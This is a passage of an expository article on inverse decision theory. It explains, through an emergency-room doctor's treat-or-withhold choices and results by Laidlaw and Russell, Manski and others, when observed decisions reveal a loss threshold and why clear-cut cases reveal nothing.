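# Whether observed decisions can reveal a loss function when the correct choice is clear

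## Loss functions, probabilities and decision thresholds

A loss function measures how bad each kind of mistake is for a decision-maker. In its simplest form, it takes the decision somebody made and the correct decision, and returns a number that is higher for worse results. Decision theory normally uses probabilities and losses to find the decision with the lowest expected loss. In inverse decision theory, an observer, who may be a person or an algorithm, instead starts from what somebody decided in a number of cases and tries to find which loss functions would make those decisions the best ones available.

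Kalatu Davies, in a doctoral thesis of May 2005, and Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, named the problem of inferring a loss function from decisions and applied it to medical treatment rules. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, presented what they describe as the first statistical analysis of the problem, including a theorem on how many decisions an observer needs. Their claim to be first holds only for inverse decision theory itself, because economists had already worked on a closely related problem. *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* (2005) works back from a series of forecasts to the loss parameters that would make the forecasts rational. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2013), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, found that recovering a forecaster's loss function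 depends critically on how much the probabilities vary from one forecast to the next.

In medicine, probabilities are often easier to specify than losses. Swartz and colleagues point out that losses can be hard to specify when both patients' health and money are at stake, so it may be simpler to take a treatment rule that doctors already accept and work out which losses would justify it. An observer who knows the loss function can also check whether doctors' trade-offs agree with official guidelines, or predict what the same doctors would do with a different mix of patients. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates loss functions from the decisions of language models.

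Some decisions reveal far more about a person's loss function than others. A doctor who treats an unmistakable heart attack does what any doctor would do, so an observer learns nothing about how she weighs a missed heart attack against a needless treatment. The mathematics of a single yes-or-no decision shows why, and what kind of case would reveal more.

### The doctor and the table of costs

Laidlaw and Russell's running example is an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient with chest pain for a heart attack. Her only information is the observation x, which consists of the patient's medical records and test results. The correct decision, Y, is 1 (treat) if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 (withhold treatment) if not. She can't see Y, but she can form the posterior probability q(x), the probability that treating is correct given x. If ten out of every hundred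 patients with these findings are having a heart attack, q(x) is 0.1. Each of the hundred either is or isn't having one, so the 0.1 reflects how much the doctor can tell from the findings.

Either of two decisions can be made, and either can be correct, which gives four outcomes, each with a loss. In the symbols below, the first index is the decision made and the second is the correct decision.

| | No heart attack (0 is correct) | Heart attack (1 is correct) |
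|---|---|---|
| Doctor withholds treatment (0) | C₀₀ | C₀₁ (false negative) |
| Doctor treats (1) | C₁₀ (false positive) | C₁₁ |

The costs need not be monetary. They can be pain, lost years of life, a bed that another patient needed, or a mixture of these. The only restriction is that in each column the mistake costs more than the correct decision, so C₁₀ > C₀₀ and C₀₁ > C₁₁. Elkan (2001) calls these the "reasonableness" conditions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on automatic classifiers, and shows what happens without them. If treating a healthy patient cost no more than leaving her alone, while missing a heart attack still cost more than treating it, the best policy would be to treat everybody, whatever their probability of a heart attack.

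### From four costs to one number

Most of the information in the loss table has no effect on any decision, so we don't need to recover all four numbers from a record of yes-or-no choices.

A patient without a heart attack incurs a loss of at least C₀₀ whatever the doctor does, so we can subtract C₀₀ from both entries in that column. Withholding treatment then has a loss of 0, and treating has a loss of C₁₀ − C₀₀, the extra harm of a needless treatment. Subtracting C₁₁ from both entries in the heart-attack column leaves a loss of 0 for treating and C₀₁ − C₁₁ for withholding, the extra harm of a miss. The doctor doesn't control which column a patient belongs to, so these subtractions lower the average loss per patient by P(Y = 0)·C₀₀ + P(Y = 1)·C₁₁ under every decision rule and leave the ranking of the rules unchanged.

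Two costs remain. Divide both by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and call the cost of the false positive c:

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁)

The false negative then has a loss of 1 − c, where c is the loss parameter. Under the reasonableness conditions, c lies strictly between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell write the expected loss of any decision rule under the original table as a times its expected loss under the reduced table, plus b. Here a is the denominator above and b is the amount the subtraction removed. Since a is positive, whichever rule is best under one table is best under the other.

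In an invented example, leaving a healthy patient untreated has a loss of 0 and treating her has a loss of 1. A heart attack does damage even when the doctor treats it, so a treated one has a loss of 3 and an untreated one has a loss of 12. The extra harm of needless treatment is 1 and the extra harm of a miss is 12 − 3 = 9, which gives c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Losses of 0, 1, 0 and 9, in the same order, give the same c, so no record of this doctor's decisions could reveal that a treated heart attack has a loss of 3.

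Elkan notes that adding the same constant to all four entries, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves every optimal decision unchanged. These two operations reduce the table to two free numbers, but the optimal decisions depend on only one. The subtraction above removes the other because it shifts each column by its own constant.

### The threshold rule

For a patient with posterior probability q, each option can go wrong in one way. If the doctor treats, the mistake is a false positive, which has probability 1 − q and cost c. If she withholds, the mistake is a false negative, which has probability q and cost 1 − c. The expected losses are therefore

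- treat: (1 − q)c
- withhold: q(1 − c)

Treating is at least as good as not treating when (1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c). Expanding both sides gives c − qc ≤ q − qc, which simplifies to c ≤ q. So the doctor should treat exactly when the probability of a heart attack, q, is at least c. Under this threshold rule, c is both the relative loss from a false positive and the probability at which the decision changes.

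With a needless treatment at 1 and a missed heart attack at 9, the sums come out as follows.

| Probability of a heart attack | Expected loss if she treats | Expected loss if she withholds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | withhold |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 | treat |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 | treat |

She treats when the risk is 10% or higher (at exactly 10% either choice is equally good, and the convention is to treat). At 20% she is right to treat, even though the patient is probably not having a heart attack. Similarly, Elkan notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

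On the reduced scale, the difference between the two expected losses is (1 − q)c − q(1 − c) = c − q, so the wrong choice raises the expected loss by exactly the distance between q and c. This increase is large far from the threshold and almost zero near it. Laidlaw and Russell prove the corresponding uniqueness result: a rule that departs from the threshold rule with any positive probability, other than at the tie, has a strictly higher expected loss. Uniqueness is essential for the inverse problem because if several quite different rules were all optimal for the same c, the observer could not infer a doctor's threshold from her choices.

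In medicine, the rule takes the form of Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate in *The threshold model revisited*. The treatment threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is again 0.1. Many clinicians prefer to think in odds, and a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy when the risk of high-grade cancer is 10% or higher therefore treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. At a threshold of 20% the ratio falls to four, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* shows for a patient who would accept a biopsy at that risk or higher.

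### What the number leaves out

If the doctor's losses are multiplied by ten, so that a needless treatment has a loss of 10 and a missed heart attack a loss of 90, the formula still gives c = 10/100 = 0.1 and she treats the same patients as before. Her choices reveal the nine-to-one ratio between the losses, but not their absolute size. Two doctors with the same ratio will have similar treatment records even if one minds every error far more than the other. Recovering the loss function from treat-or-withhold decisions can therefore only mean recovering c.

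Values alone do not determine c, because the cost of withholding treatment depends on how much good the treatment would have done. Vickers and colleagues imagine a preventive drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and carries a 1% risk of an equally harmful side effect. A patient should take it if their risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Two doctors with thresholds of 10% and 5% might therefore agree on how bad a heart attack is but disagree about the drug's effects.

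### What an observer can and cannot pin down

An observer who doesn't know c can infer its range from the doctor's decisions. If she withheld treatment from patients at 4% and 7% and treated patients at 12% and 30%, the decision at 7% means that c is above 0.07, and the decision at 12% means that it is at most 0.12. This range is the identified interval, the set of values of c that fit all the observed decisions. It implies that the doctor considers a missed heart attack between about 7 and 13 times as bad as a needless treatment. The decisions at 4% and 30% don't narrow the interval, because the other two already imply them.

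More decisions do not necessarily narrow the interval. The loss parameter is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data would let the observer recover it to any precision. Whether it is identifiable depends on the whole situation, including which patients arrive. If no patient ever had a risk between 7% and 12%, a million more decisions would not narrow the interval.

An "obvious" choice can mean one where the truth is certain or one that is easy for a particular person. In a clear case the truth is certain, so q(x) is 0 or 1 and the observation settles which decision is correct. Laidlaw and Russell say that a decision problem has no uncertainty when practically every case in it is of this kind. A choice is easy for a particular person when q(x) lies far from her own c. Vickers and colleagues suggest that a doctor and patient would agree to skip the biopsy at a 1% risk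 of cancer and to go ahead at 99%. The truth isn't certain at either risk, since one patient in a hundred will be an exception. Skipping the biopsy at 1% still rules out some loss functions, because somebody who thought a missed cancer 199 times as bad as a needless biopsy would have c = 0.005 and would want the biopsy.

A case is borderline when q(x) is close to the decision-maker's own c, which need not be where the truth is most uncertain. A diagnosis is most uncertain when the probability of a heart attack is 50%, yet our doctor, with c = 0.1, treats such a patient without hesitation. Her borderline patients are the ones near 10%, most of whom are not having a heart attack. A colleague who regarded the two mistakes as equally bad would have c = 0.5 and would find the 50% patient borderline.

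### What the observer has to assume

The step from a switch in behaviour to a value of c rests on several assumptions, which together make up the basic model:

1. The observer knows the probabilities, that is, q(x) for every case in the record.
2. The decision-maker shares them. When the observer puts a patient at 12%, so does she.
3. She minimises expected loss, and may use any decision rule to do so.
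4. Her loss depends only on the decision made and the correct decision, so a single c governs all the cases.

In the model, she also chooses between two options using the information she already has. Laidlaw and Russell argue that a choice among many options reduces to choices between pairs if adding or removing a third option never reverses a preference between two others. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the doctor can also gather more evidence by ordering a test. This replaces the single threshold with two, and the doctor orders the test when the probability of disease falls between them.

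Any of the four assumptions can fail in a real hospital. Laidlaw and Russell concede that an observer rarely knows the probabilities in practice, though statistics has many methods for estimating them. They also concede that people may not minimise expected loss at all. The fourth assumption fails whenever a doctor adapts to the individual patient, as she might for a parent of young children who is desperate not to have a cancer missed. If the observer can see the characteristic that matters, they can fix this fairly easily by sorting the cases by it and estimating a separate c for each group.

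The second and third are harder to check, because a failure of either can look just like an unusual loss function. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that thresholds calculated from the classic model have typically seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use, and they give violations of expected utility as one possible reason. Suppose the calculated threshold is 10%, but a doctor treats only patients whose risk is at least 30%. She may think needless treatment is much worse than the calculation assumes, she may underestimate her patients' risks, or she may not be weighing expected losses at all. An observer who assumes the basic model will infer that c is 0.3 in all three cases.

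## Learning the threshold from borderline cases

When all four assumptions of the basic model hold, the observer can estimate c by working out q(x) for every case in the record, then picking any number above the q of every "no" and at or below the q of every "yes". Laidlaw and Russell call such a number consistent with the observed decisions. Suppose eight patients with chest pain arrive one after another. The observer at first knows only that c lies between 0 and 1, and updates the identified interval after each decision.

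| Patient | Probability of a heart attack | Doctor's decision | c is above | c is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | treat | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3% | withhold | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 22% | treat | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 97% | treat | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 8% | withhold | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1% | withhold | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 11% | treat | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 6% | withhold | 0.08 | 0.11 |

At the end, c is above 0.08 and at most 0.11, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between about 8 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless treatment. Patients 4, 6 and 8 did not narrow the interval because their risks lay outside it. Only a patient with a risk between 8% and 11% would narrow it further, and an observer who could choose whom to ask about would pick someone near 9.5%.

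Any threshold in the interval is consistent with the observed decisions. The midpoint, 0.095, is a sensible estimate because it can be off by at most 0.015, half the interval's width.

Some records don't fit any single value of c. If the doctor had treated the patient at 6% but not the one at 11%, for example, the observer would know that at least one assumption had failed. But a clean switch from "withhold" to "treat" doesn't prove the assumptions right, as the example of the doctor who treated only from 30% upwards shows.

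### How many decisions are enough

Eight decisions left a range of only three percentage points because two of the patients happened to fall close to c. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.2 gives the number of decisions that makes this kind of luck very likely. The observer chooses a precision ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ, and wants the estimate to be within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ. The m cases must be independent draws from the same population. There must also be a positive number p_c for which both of these hold:

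- P(c < q(X) ≤ c + ε) ≥ p_c ε
- P(c − ε ≤ q(X) < c) ≥ p_c ε

Any consistent estimate then achieves the required precision and confidence if

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

where log is the natural logarithm. The number p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p_c is 1 and a band five percentage points wide contains 5% of the patients. The two bands leave out c itself, because a doctor who is exactly indifferent may decide either way.

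Suppose the record includes at least one patient whose risk is in the band just above c and at least one whose risk is in the band just below it. The doctor treats the first, so a consistent estimate can't exceed that patient's risk, which is at most c + ε. She doesn't treat the second, so the estimate must be higher than that patient's risk, which is at least c − ε. The estimate is therefore within ε of c.

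We now bound the chance that one of the bands is empty. A single patient misses the upper band with probability at most 1 − p_c ε, so all m patients miss it with probability at most (1 − p_c ε)^m. Since 1 − t never exceeds e^(−t), this is at most e^(−m p_c ε). The same bound holds for the lower band. The chance that at least one band is empty is at most the sum of the two bounds, 2e^(−m p_c ε), and solving 2e^(−m p_c ε) ≤ δ for m gives the bound in the theorem.

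For a precision of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure (ε = δ = 0.05), the bound gives these numbers.

| p_c | Patients in each five-point band | Decisions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2,000 | 7,378 |

In all three rows the observer can expect about 3.7 patients in each band, since log(2/0.05) is 3.7. A hospital with few borderline patients needs a long record only because it takes a long time to see that many.

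With p_c = 1, cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% raises the requirement only from 74 decisions to 106. Halving ε instead doubles the requirement from 74 to 148, if the density stays the same. An opinion poll, by comparison, needs four times as many respondents to halve its margin of error, because it has to average out random variation. The basic model has no such variation, as every decision falls on the correct side of c. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can guarantee the same precision with far fewer decisions.

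The condition has to hold on both sides of c. If family doctors refer only patients whose risk is above 15%, a specialist with c = 0.1 treats every one of them. The observer learns that c is no higher than the lowest risk in the record, but the specialist's decisions would be the same if c were 0.01, meaning she considered a missed heart attack 99 times as bad as a needless treatment.

The theorem also assumes that the observer's probabilities are exact. If the observer's risk model puts every patient three points too high, the estimate of c will also converge to a value three points too high. More decisions narrow the interval but don't correct this error.

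### Predicting decisions is easier than recovering c

An observer who only wants to predict the doctor's next decisions needs far fewer cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that log(2/δ)/ε cases are enough to learn a threshold rule that gets at most a fraction ε of new cases wrong. The result holds for any distribution of cases, whatever the density near the threshold. With ε = δ = 0.05, the requirement is again 74. In the hospital where p_c is 0.01, 74 decisions are therefore enough to predict the doctor's decisions with 95% accuracy, while guaranteeing an estimate of her c to within 0.05 takes 7,378.

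The proof in Vaughan's lecture notes, *Introduction to the PAC Model* (2011), shows why. An estimated threshold mispredicts exactly the cases that fall between it and the true threshold. Vaughan therefore extends a band on each side of the true threshold until each contains a fraction ε of the cases. Where cases are rare, the bands are long and the estimate may be far from the true threshold, but it still mispredicts few cases. Laidlaw and Russell fix the length of their bands, so they have to assume that enough cases fall inside. The two bounds are otherwise the same, since replacing ε with p_c ε in the prediction bound gives Theorem 4.2.

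In an extreme case, a wrong estimate of c does not reduce predictive accuracy. Suppose half the patients in a ward have risks below 2% and the other half have risks above 60%. The doctor's c is 0.1, but the observer estimates it as 0.3. The observer will predict every decision in this ward correctly, while believing that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 2.3 times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually considers it 9 times as bad. The error will show only if the doctor moves to a ward with patients whose risks are between 10% and 30%, because she will treat all of them and the observer will have predicted that she treats none.

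Even where borderline patients are common, small errors in c do patients little harm. Suppose a computer made the decisions in the hospital where p_c is 1, using a threshold 0.05 away from the doctor's. It would decide differently from her for about 5% of patients. Each different decision raises the expected loss by the distance between q and c, which averages 0.025 here, so the average extra loss is 0.00125 per patient. On the same scale, a missed heart attack has a loss of 0.9. The decisions that reveal most about c are therefore those where a wrong choice adds the least expected loss.

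Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is for. A system that only has to imitate the doctor on the same kind of patients doesn't need an accurate c. Laidlaw and Russell are also interested in decision-makers who do badly by their own standards. For them, the aim is to find a better rule than the one they follow, and an observer can't tell which rule is better without knowing the loss function.

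### Uncertainty has to be near the threshold

Laidlaw and Russell's summary of their result, that preferences are easier to identify when the decision problem is more uncertain, is false if taken literally. If every patient in a ward has a 50% chance of a heart attack, the problem is as uncertain as a yes-or-no problem can be. A doctor with c at or below 0.5 treats everybody, and a doctor with c above 0.5 treats nobody. The first decision shows which side of 0.5 the threshold is on, and later decisions add nothing. With c = 0.1, the density condition fails for any useful precision because no patient has a risk near 10%. It fails even with c = 0.48, because the doctor has patients just above her threshold but none below it.

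In a second ward, risks are spread evenly between 5% and 15%. Outcomes are much less uncertain here, since guessing "no heart attack" every time would be right for about 90% of patients, against 50% in the first ward. Yet for a doctor with c = 0.1, the density of risks near the threshold is 10, and 37 decisions are enough to find c to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A colleague with c = 0.5 would withhold treatment from all of these patients, so an observer would learn only that her c is above the highest risk in the record.

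Changing how much the doctor knows about a fixed group of patients gives the same answer. Suppose 20% of them are having a heart attack. With no records or tests, she puts every patient's risk at 20%, and if her c is 0.1 she treats them all. The observer learns that c is at most 0.2. If test results sort the patients into risks from 1% to 80%, some will fall near 10%, and her decisions about them will narrow the range for c. A perfect test would move every patient's risk to 0 or 1, and her decisions would reveal nothing about c. Each improvement in the tests reduces her uncertainty, but the information her decisions give about c first rises and then falls.

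The theorem doesn't depend on the slogan, because its condition concerns p_c, not the total amount of uncertainty. Some uncertainty is necessary, but it has to be near the threshold c. Since the observer doesn't know c in advance, the safest record has risks spread over the whole range in which c might lie. Lieli and Stinchcombe's finding about forecasters, that recovery depends on how much the probabilities vary, fits this better than the slogan does.

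### Manski's support conditions

Economists had worked out a similar condition in the 1980s for a more general model of yes-or-no choices. In Charles Manski's version, a person chooses "yes" when xβ + u is at least zero, where x is a list of characteristics the observer can see, β is the list of weights the person gives them, and u is everything the observer can't see. Manski's only assumption about u is that its median is zero whatever the value of x. The person is therefore more likely to choose "yes" when xβ is positive and "no" when it is negative. His maximum score estimator picks the weights for which the sign of xβ correctly predicts the most observed choices.

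The doctor fits this model if x consists of her patient's risk q and the constant 1, with weights 1 and −c. Then xβ is q − c, which is positive exactly when she should treat. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the sign of xβ, so the data can't reveal the scale of the weights, just as the doctor's decisions can't reveal the absolute size of her losses.

Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, show that the true weights can be distinguished from a rival set if and only if cases for which the two predict different signs occur with positive probability. For the doctor, these are the patients whose risk lies between the true c and the rival value. An observer can tell c = 0.10 from c = 0.12 only if some patients have risks between 10% and 12%. To rule out every rival value, the observer needs patients with risks arbitrarily close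 to c on both sides. Laidlaw and Russell's condition is a quantitative version of this one, because p_c also measures how common those patients are and therefore how long the observer has to wait for them.

Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985) covers the opposite case. If the characteristics have a bounded range and xβ always stays at least some fixed distance from zero, the weights are not identifiable, even up to scale. In the hospital, the condition on xβ means that no patient's risk comes within some fixed distance of c.

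Manski's best-known condition for identification is sufficient but stronger than necessary. It has two parts. First, the characteristics must not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Second, at least one characteristic with a non-zero weight must have positive density everywhere on the real line, whatever values the others take. Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data*, explains that the first part puts bounds on the weights and the second prevents a "local failure of identification".

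The doctor's patients satisfy the first part if they have at least two different risks. The ward where everybody is at 50% fails it. A hospital that sees only clear cases, some at 0 and some at 1, passes the first part but fails the second. No set of probabilities can strictly satisfy the second part, because probabilities are confined to the range from 0 to 1. Writing the risks as log-odds, which run from minus infinity to plus infinity, solves this. Manski requires density everywhere because his condition has to work for any weights the person might have, while Theorem 4.2 requires it only around the doctor's actual c.

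Real data often fail the second part. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) points out that such conditions could not hold if the population contained only the finitely many points in an actual data set. For example, if a hospital risk score reports risks only in steps of five percentage points, a doctor with c = 0.08 will withhold treatment at 5% and treat at 10%, and observing more patients will not narrow the interval around c any further. Theorem 4.2 still applies at ε = 0.05, because both neighbouring scores lie within five points of c, but not at ε = 0.01. For Manski's model, Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, derives the tightest possible bounds on the weights when every characteristic takes only discrete values, and examines how those bounds change as the values of one characteristic become more closely spaced.

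Separate values can also put a case exactly on the threshold, where the person chooses "yes" and "no" equally often. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) shows that the maximum score estimator makes no use of such a case. The estimator weights each case by how far the frequency of "yes" is from the cutoff, and here that distance is zero. Yet this case should be the most informative of all, because it means that xβ is exactly zero.

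Allowing for u means that more data is needed to estimate the threshold precisely. The error of the maximum score estimator shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with twice as much in the basic model. The two settings differ most near the threshold, where Manski's decision-maker may choose almost at random but the doctor in the basic model still chooses correctly every time.

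An observer who can't recover the weights may still be able to predict choices. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2026) presents classification rules for doing so when the characteristics take discrete values and the weights are known only within bounds. The rules minimise the largest regret, or shortfall from the best possible rule, under any weights within those bounds. In the example of the doctor whose patients have scores in steps of five points, prediction is easy because any threshold above 5% and at most 10% predicts all her decisions. The choice among these thresholds matters only if the hospital adopts a finer score.

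## Why clear cases cannot reveal the loss function

Suppose a hospital gets a perfect test for heart attacks, so that every patient's risk is either 0 or 1. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats everyone who tests positive, since 1 is above 0.1, and nobody who tests negative, since 0 is below it. A doctor with c = 0.9 does the same, as does every doctor with c between 0 and 1. These doctors would all treat the same patients, so an observer cannot work out a doctor's c from their decisions, however many are recorded.

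In a clear case, the right decision has an expected loss of 0, whatever c is. The value of c affects only how bad the wrong decision would be, so the doctor will choose the right one as long as both kinds of mistake have a loss above zero. Clear cases therefore show only that the doctor prefers correct decisions to mistakes, which is already an assumption of the basic model. Laidlaw and Russell liken each decision to a choice between two lotteries. In a clear case, the outcome of each lottery is certain, so the doctor never has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

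The same thing happens in court when a defendant has confessed and the evidence is irrefutable. One juror may think that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which gives c = 10/11, or about 0.91. Another may think the two mistakes are equally bad, which gives c = 0.5. Both vote to convict. If the evidence is circumstantial and puts the probability of guilt at 80%, the first juror votes to acquit and the second still votes to convict.

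This argument assumes the basic model, in which nobody makes random errors. If a doctor made such errors less often when they were more serious, her error rates in clear cases would give some information about c.

### Two doctors with the same record

Most hospitals see some uncertain cases among the clear ones. For such hospitals, Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.11 gives a number of decisions below which no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of c. The proof uses two hypothetical doctors, one with c = 1/2 − ε and the other with c = 1/2 + ε, who work in the same unusual hospital. Patients' risks there have density p_c between 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2 + 2ε. All other patients are clear cases, half with risk 0 and half with risk 1.

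For example, with ε = 0.05 and p_c = 1, the doctors' thresholds are 45% and 55%. One patient in five has a risk between 40% and 60%, two in five are certainly having a heart attack, and two in five certainly aren't.

1. As long as every patient so far has been a clear case, the two doctors have made identical decisions, and the observer would hold the same record whichever of them made it.
2. The uncertain band contains a share 4p_c ε of the patients, so m patients in a row are all clear with probability (1 − 4p_c ε)^m. Since 1 − u is at least e^(−2u) for any u between 0 and 1/2, this probability is at least e^(−8p_c εm). It exceeds 2δ whenever m is below log(1/2δ) / (8p_c ε).
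3. The observer's estimate is either at most 1/2 or above it. Given the same record, it falls on each side equally often for both doctors. If it is at most 1/2 at least half the time, it misses the doctor at 1/2 + ε by at least ε at least half the time. Otherwise it misses the doctor at 1/2 − ε more than half the time.
4. For one of the two doctors, the estimate therefore fails with a probability greater than half of 2δ, which is δ.

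So if m < log(1/2δ) / (8p_c ε), then for every method there is a decision problem where its estimate of c is off by at least ε with probability greater than δ. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/4, δ to be at most 1/2 and p_c to be at most 1/(8ε). These conditions keep the band between 0 and 1 and make the inequality in step 2 valid.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the table compares this minimum with the number that Theorem 4.2 proves to be enough.

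| p_c | Patients with risks of 40–60% in the proof's hospital | Minimum from Theorem 4.11 | Enough by Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 6 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 50 | 58 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 500 | 576 | 7,378 |

In every row, the sufficient number of decisions is about 13 times the minimum. This ratio depends on δ but not on p_c or ε, which is why Laidlaw and Russell call their rates "minimax optimal up to constant factors". "Minimax" means the comparison is for the hardest decision problem a method might face. A better method might need only a fraction of the 7,378 decisions, but it would still need about ten times as many if borderline patients were ten times rarer.

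Part of the gap arises because the proof counts any patient in the band as enough to tell the doctors apart. But both doctors would withhold treatment from a patient at 42% and treat one at 58%. They disagree only about patients from 45% up to 55%. Those patients make up half of the band, so counting only them doubles the minimum, from 6 decisions to 12 when p_c = 1 and from 576 to 1,152 when p_c = 0.01.

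### A record with no uncertain cases

If the uncertain band is empty, the two doctors' records are certain to match. Laidlaw and Russell's Corollary 4.12 covers decision problems with no uncertainty, for any ε below 1/4. For any method of estimating c, there is a value of c for which the estimate is wrong by at least ε with probability at least 1/2, however many decisions are observed.

The corollary doesn't imply that every estimate is wrong, because the value of c is chosen after the method is fixed. An observer who always answers 0.3 is exactly right about a doctor whose c is 0.3 and badly wrong about one whose c is 0.8, and would give both answers without opening the records. The probability of 1/2 allows for methods that involve chance. An observer who tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.6 will be right half the time about a doctor whose c is either value.

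The value of c for which a method fails can also change with the length of the record. A method could output 0.4 after an even number of patients and 0.6 after an odd number, and for a doctor whose c is 0.6 it would be correct after every other patient. As worded, the corollary states that there is a single c for which the method fails at every length. The proof establishes only a weaker version, in which c is chosen after the method and the length are fixed. The weaker version still rules out learning, because the method's occasional correct outputs have nothing to do with the doctor.

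Clear cases leave an observer's beliefs about c unchanged. Suppose a survey of doctors suggests that c = 0.1 is twice as likely as c = 0.3. In the hospital with the perfect test, every decision is certain under either value, so after a million decisions 0.1 is still exactly twice as likely as 0.3. An estimate that combined the survey with these decisions might seem to be based on a very large data set, but all the information in it would come from the survey.

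### Slow learning and impossible learning

A longer record will help if patients with risks near c are rare but not if there are none, and in practice it can be hard to tell these two kinds of hospital apart. In the hospital where one patient in 500 is uncertain, there is about a 55% chance that the first 300 patients are all clear cases. An observer who has seen only those 300 can't tell whether an uncertain patient will ever arrive, unless they know how patients' risks are distributed, as Laidlaw and Russell assume they do.

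For a single threshold, identifiability is enough to recover it eventually, because the identified interval shrinks to a point as the record grows. This need not hold for richer preferences. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) examines when an observer can recover a whole utility function from a finite choice experiment, and finds that identification in the usual sense is not enough. Its positive results depend on choices that involve money, where the larger of two outcomes is objectively clear. In that setting, the paper shows that an observer can recover the preferences of somebody who maximises expected utility using their own subjective probabilities.

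### Gaps in the range of risks

Adding uncertain cases to clear ones doesn't always make c identifiable. Suppose a blood test proves a heart attack when it is positive, but leaves a 30% risk when it is negative. Every patient's q is then either 1 or 0.3. By Laidlaw and Russell's definition this problem has uncertainty, so Corollary 4.12 doesn't apply, but c still isn't identifiable. The first decision about a patient who tests negative shows whether the doctor's c is above or below 0.3, and later decisions add nothing, as in the ward where everybody is at 50%.

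The same reasoning applies to any gap in the distribution of q. With unlimited data, the identified interval runs from the highest risk below c to the lowest risk at or above c. If risks approach a limit without reaching it, that limit is the endpoint instead. Every threshold inside the interval leads to the same decisions, so c is identifiable only if the two endpoints are equal.

A gap in the risks matters only for decision-makers whose threshold falls inside it. In a hospital where patients' risks are spread over 0 to 20% and 40% to 100%, an observer can find c to any precision for a doctor whose c is 0.1 or 0.6. But a doctor whose c is 0.25 would make the same decisions as one whose c is 0.35. The observer can learn only that her c is between 0.2 and 0.4, which means she considers a missed heart attack between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a needless treatment.

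For forecasts of whether an event will happen, Lieli and Stinchcombe reach the same two-sided condition that follows from Manski and Thompson's result. To be sure of identifying the threshold, whatever its value, the observer needs probabilities in every interval between 0 and 1, however short.

They also derive an interval for an observer who sees less than the decision-maker does. Suppose the hospital's records show each patient's age but not the test results the doctor used. In one age group, let r be the share of patients having a heart attack and t the share the doctor treats. Everybody she treats has a risk of at least c, so heart attacks among treated patients make up at least tc of the group. That can't be more than r, which gives an upper limit on c. The patients she doesn't treat have risks below c, and the treated ones have risks of at most 1, so r is at most t + (1 − t)c. Rearranging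 this gives a lower limit:

(r − t) / (1 − t) ≤ c ≤ r / t

Suppose 30% of older patients are having a heart attack and the doctor treats 75% of them. The upper limit is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, and the lower limit is negative, so it doesn't narrow the range for c. Among younger patients, 12% are having a heart attack and she treats 4%. The lower limit is 0.08/0.96, or about 0.083, and the upper limit is above 1. Combining the two groups' limits puts c between 0.083 and 0.4, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 1.5 and 11 times as bad as a needless treatment. Lieli and Stinchcombe note that with enough variation between groups, the interval can narrow to a single point.

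When r and t are equal, the limits of the interval are 0 and 1, and the observer learns nothing. A doctor with a perfect test produces this pattern because she treats only the patients who are having heart attacks. If the two shares differ, some cases were uncertain, and those cases narrow the interval.

### Forecasts and the costs of error

A yes-or-no decision shows only whether a probability is above or below the threshold. Somebody who forecasts a quantity, such as next year's budget deficit, chooses a number, and even a small change in the losses from error can change that number. For these forecasts, the loss function assigns a loss to each pair of forecast and outcome. Lieli and Stinchcombe assume that an exact forecast always has a smaller loss than a wrong one, a condition they call "no bias in case of certainty".

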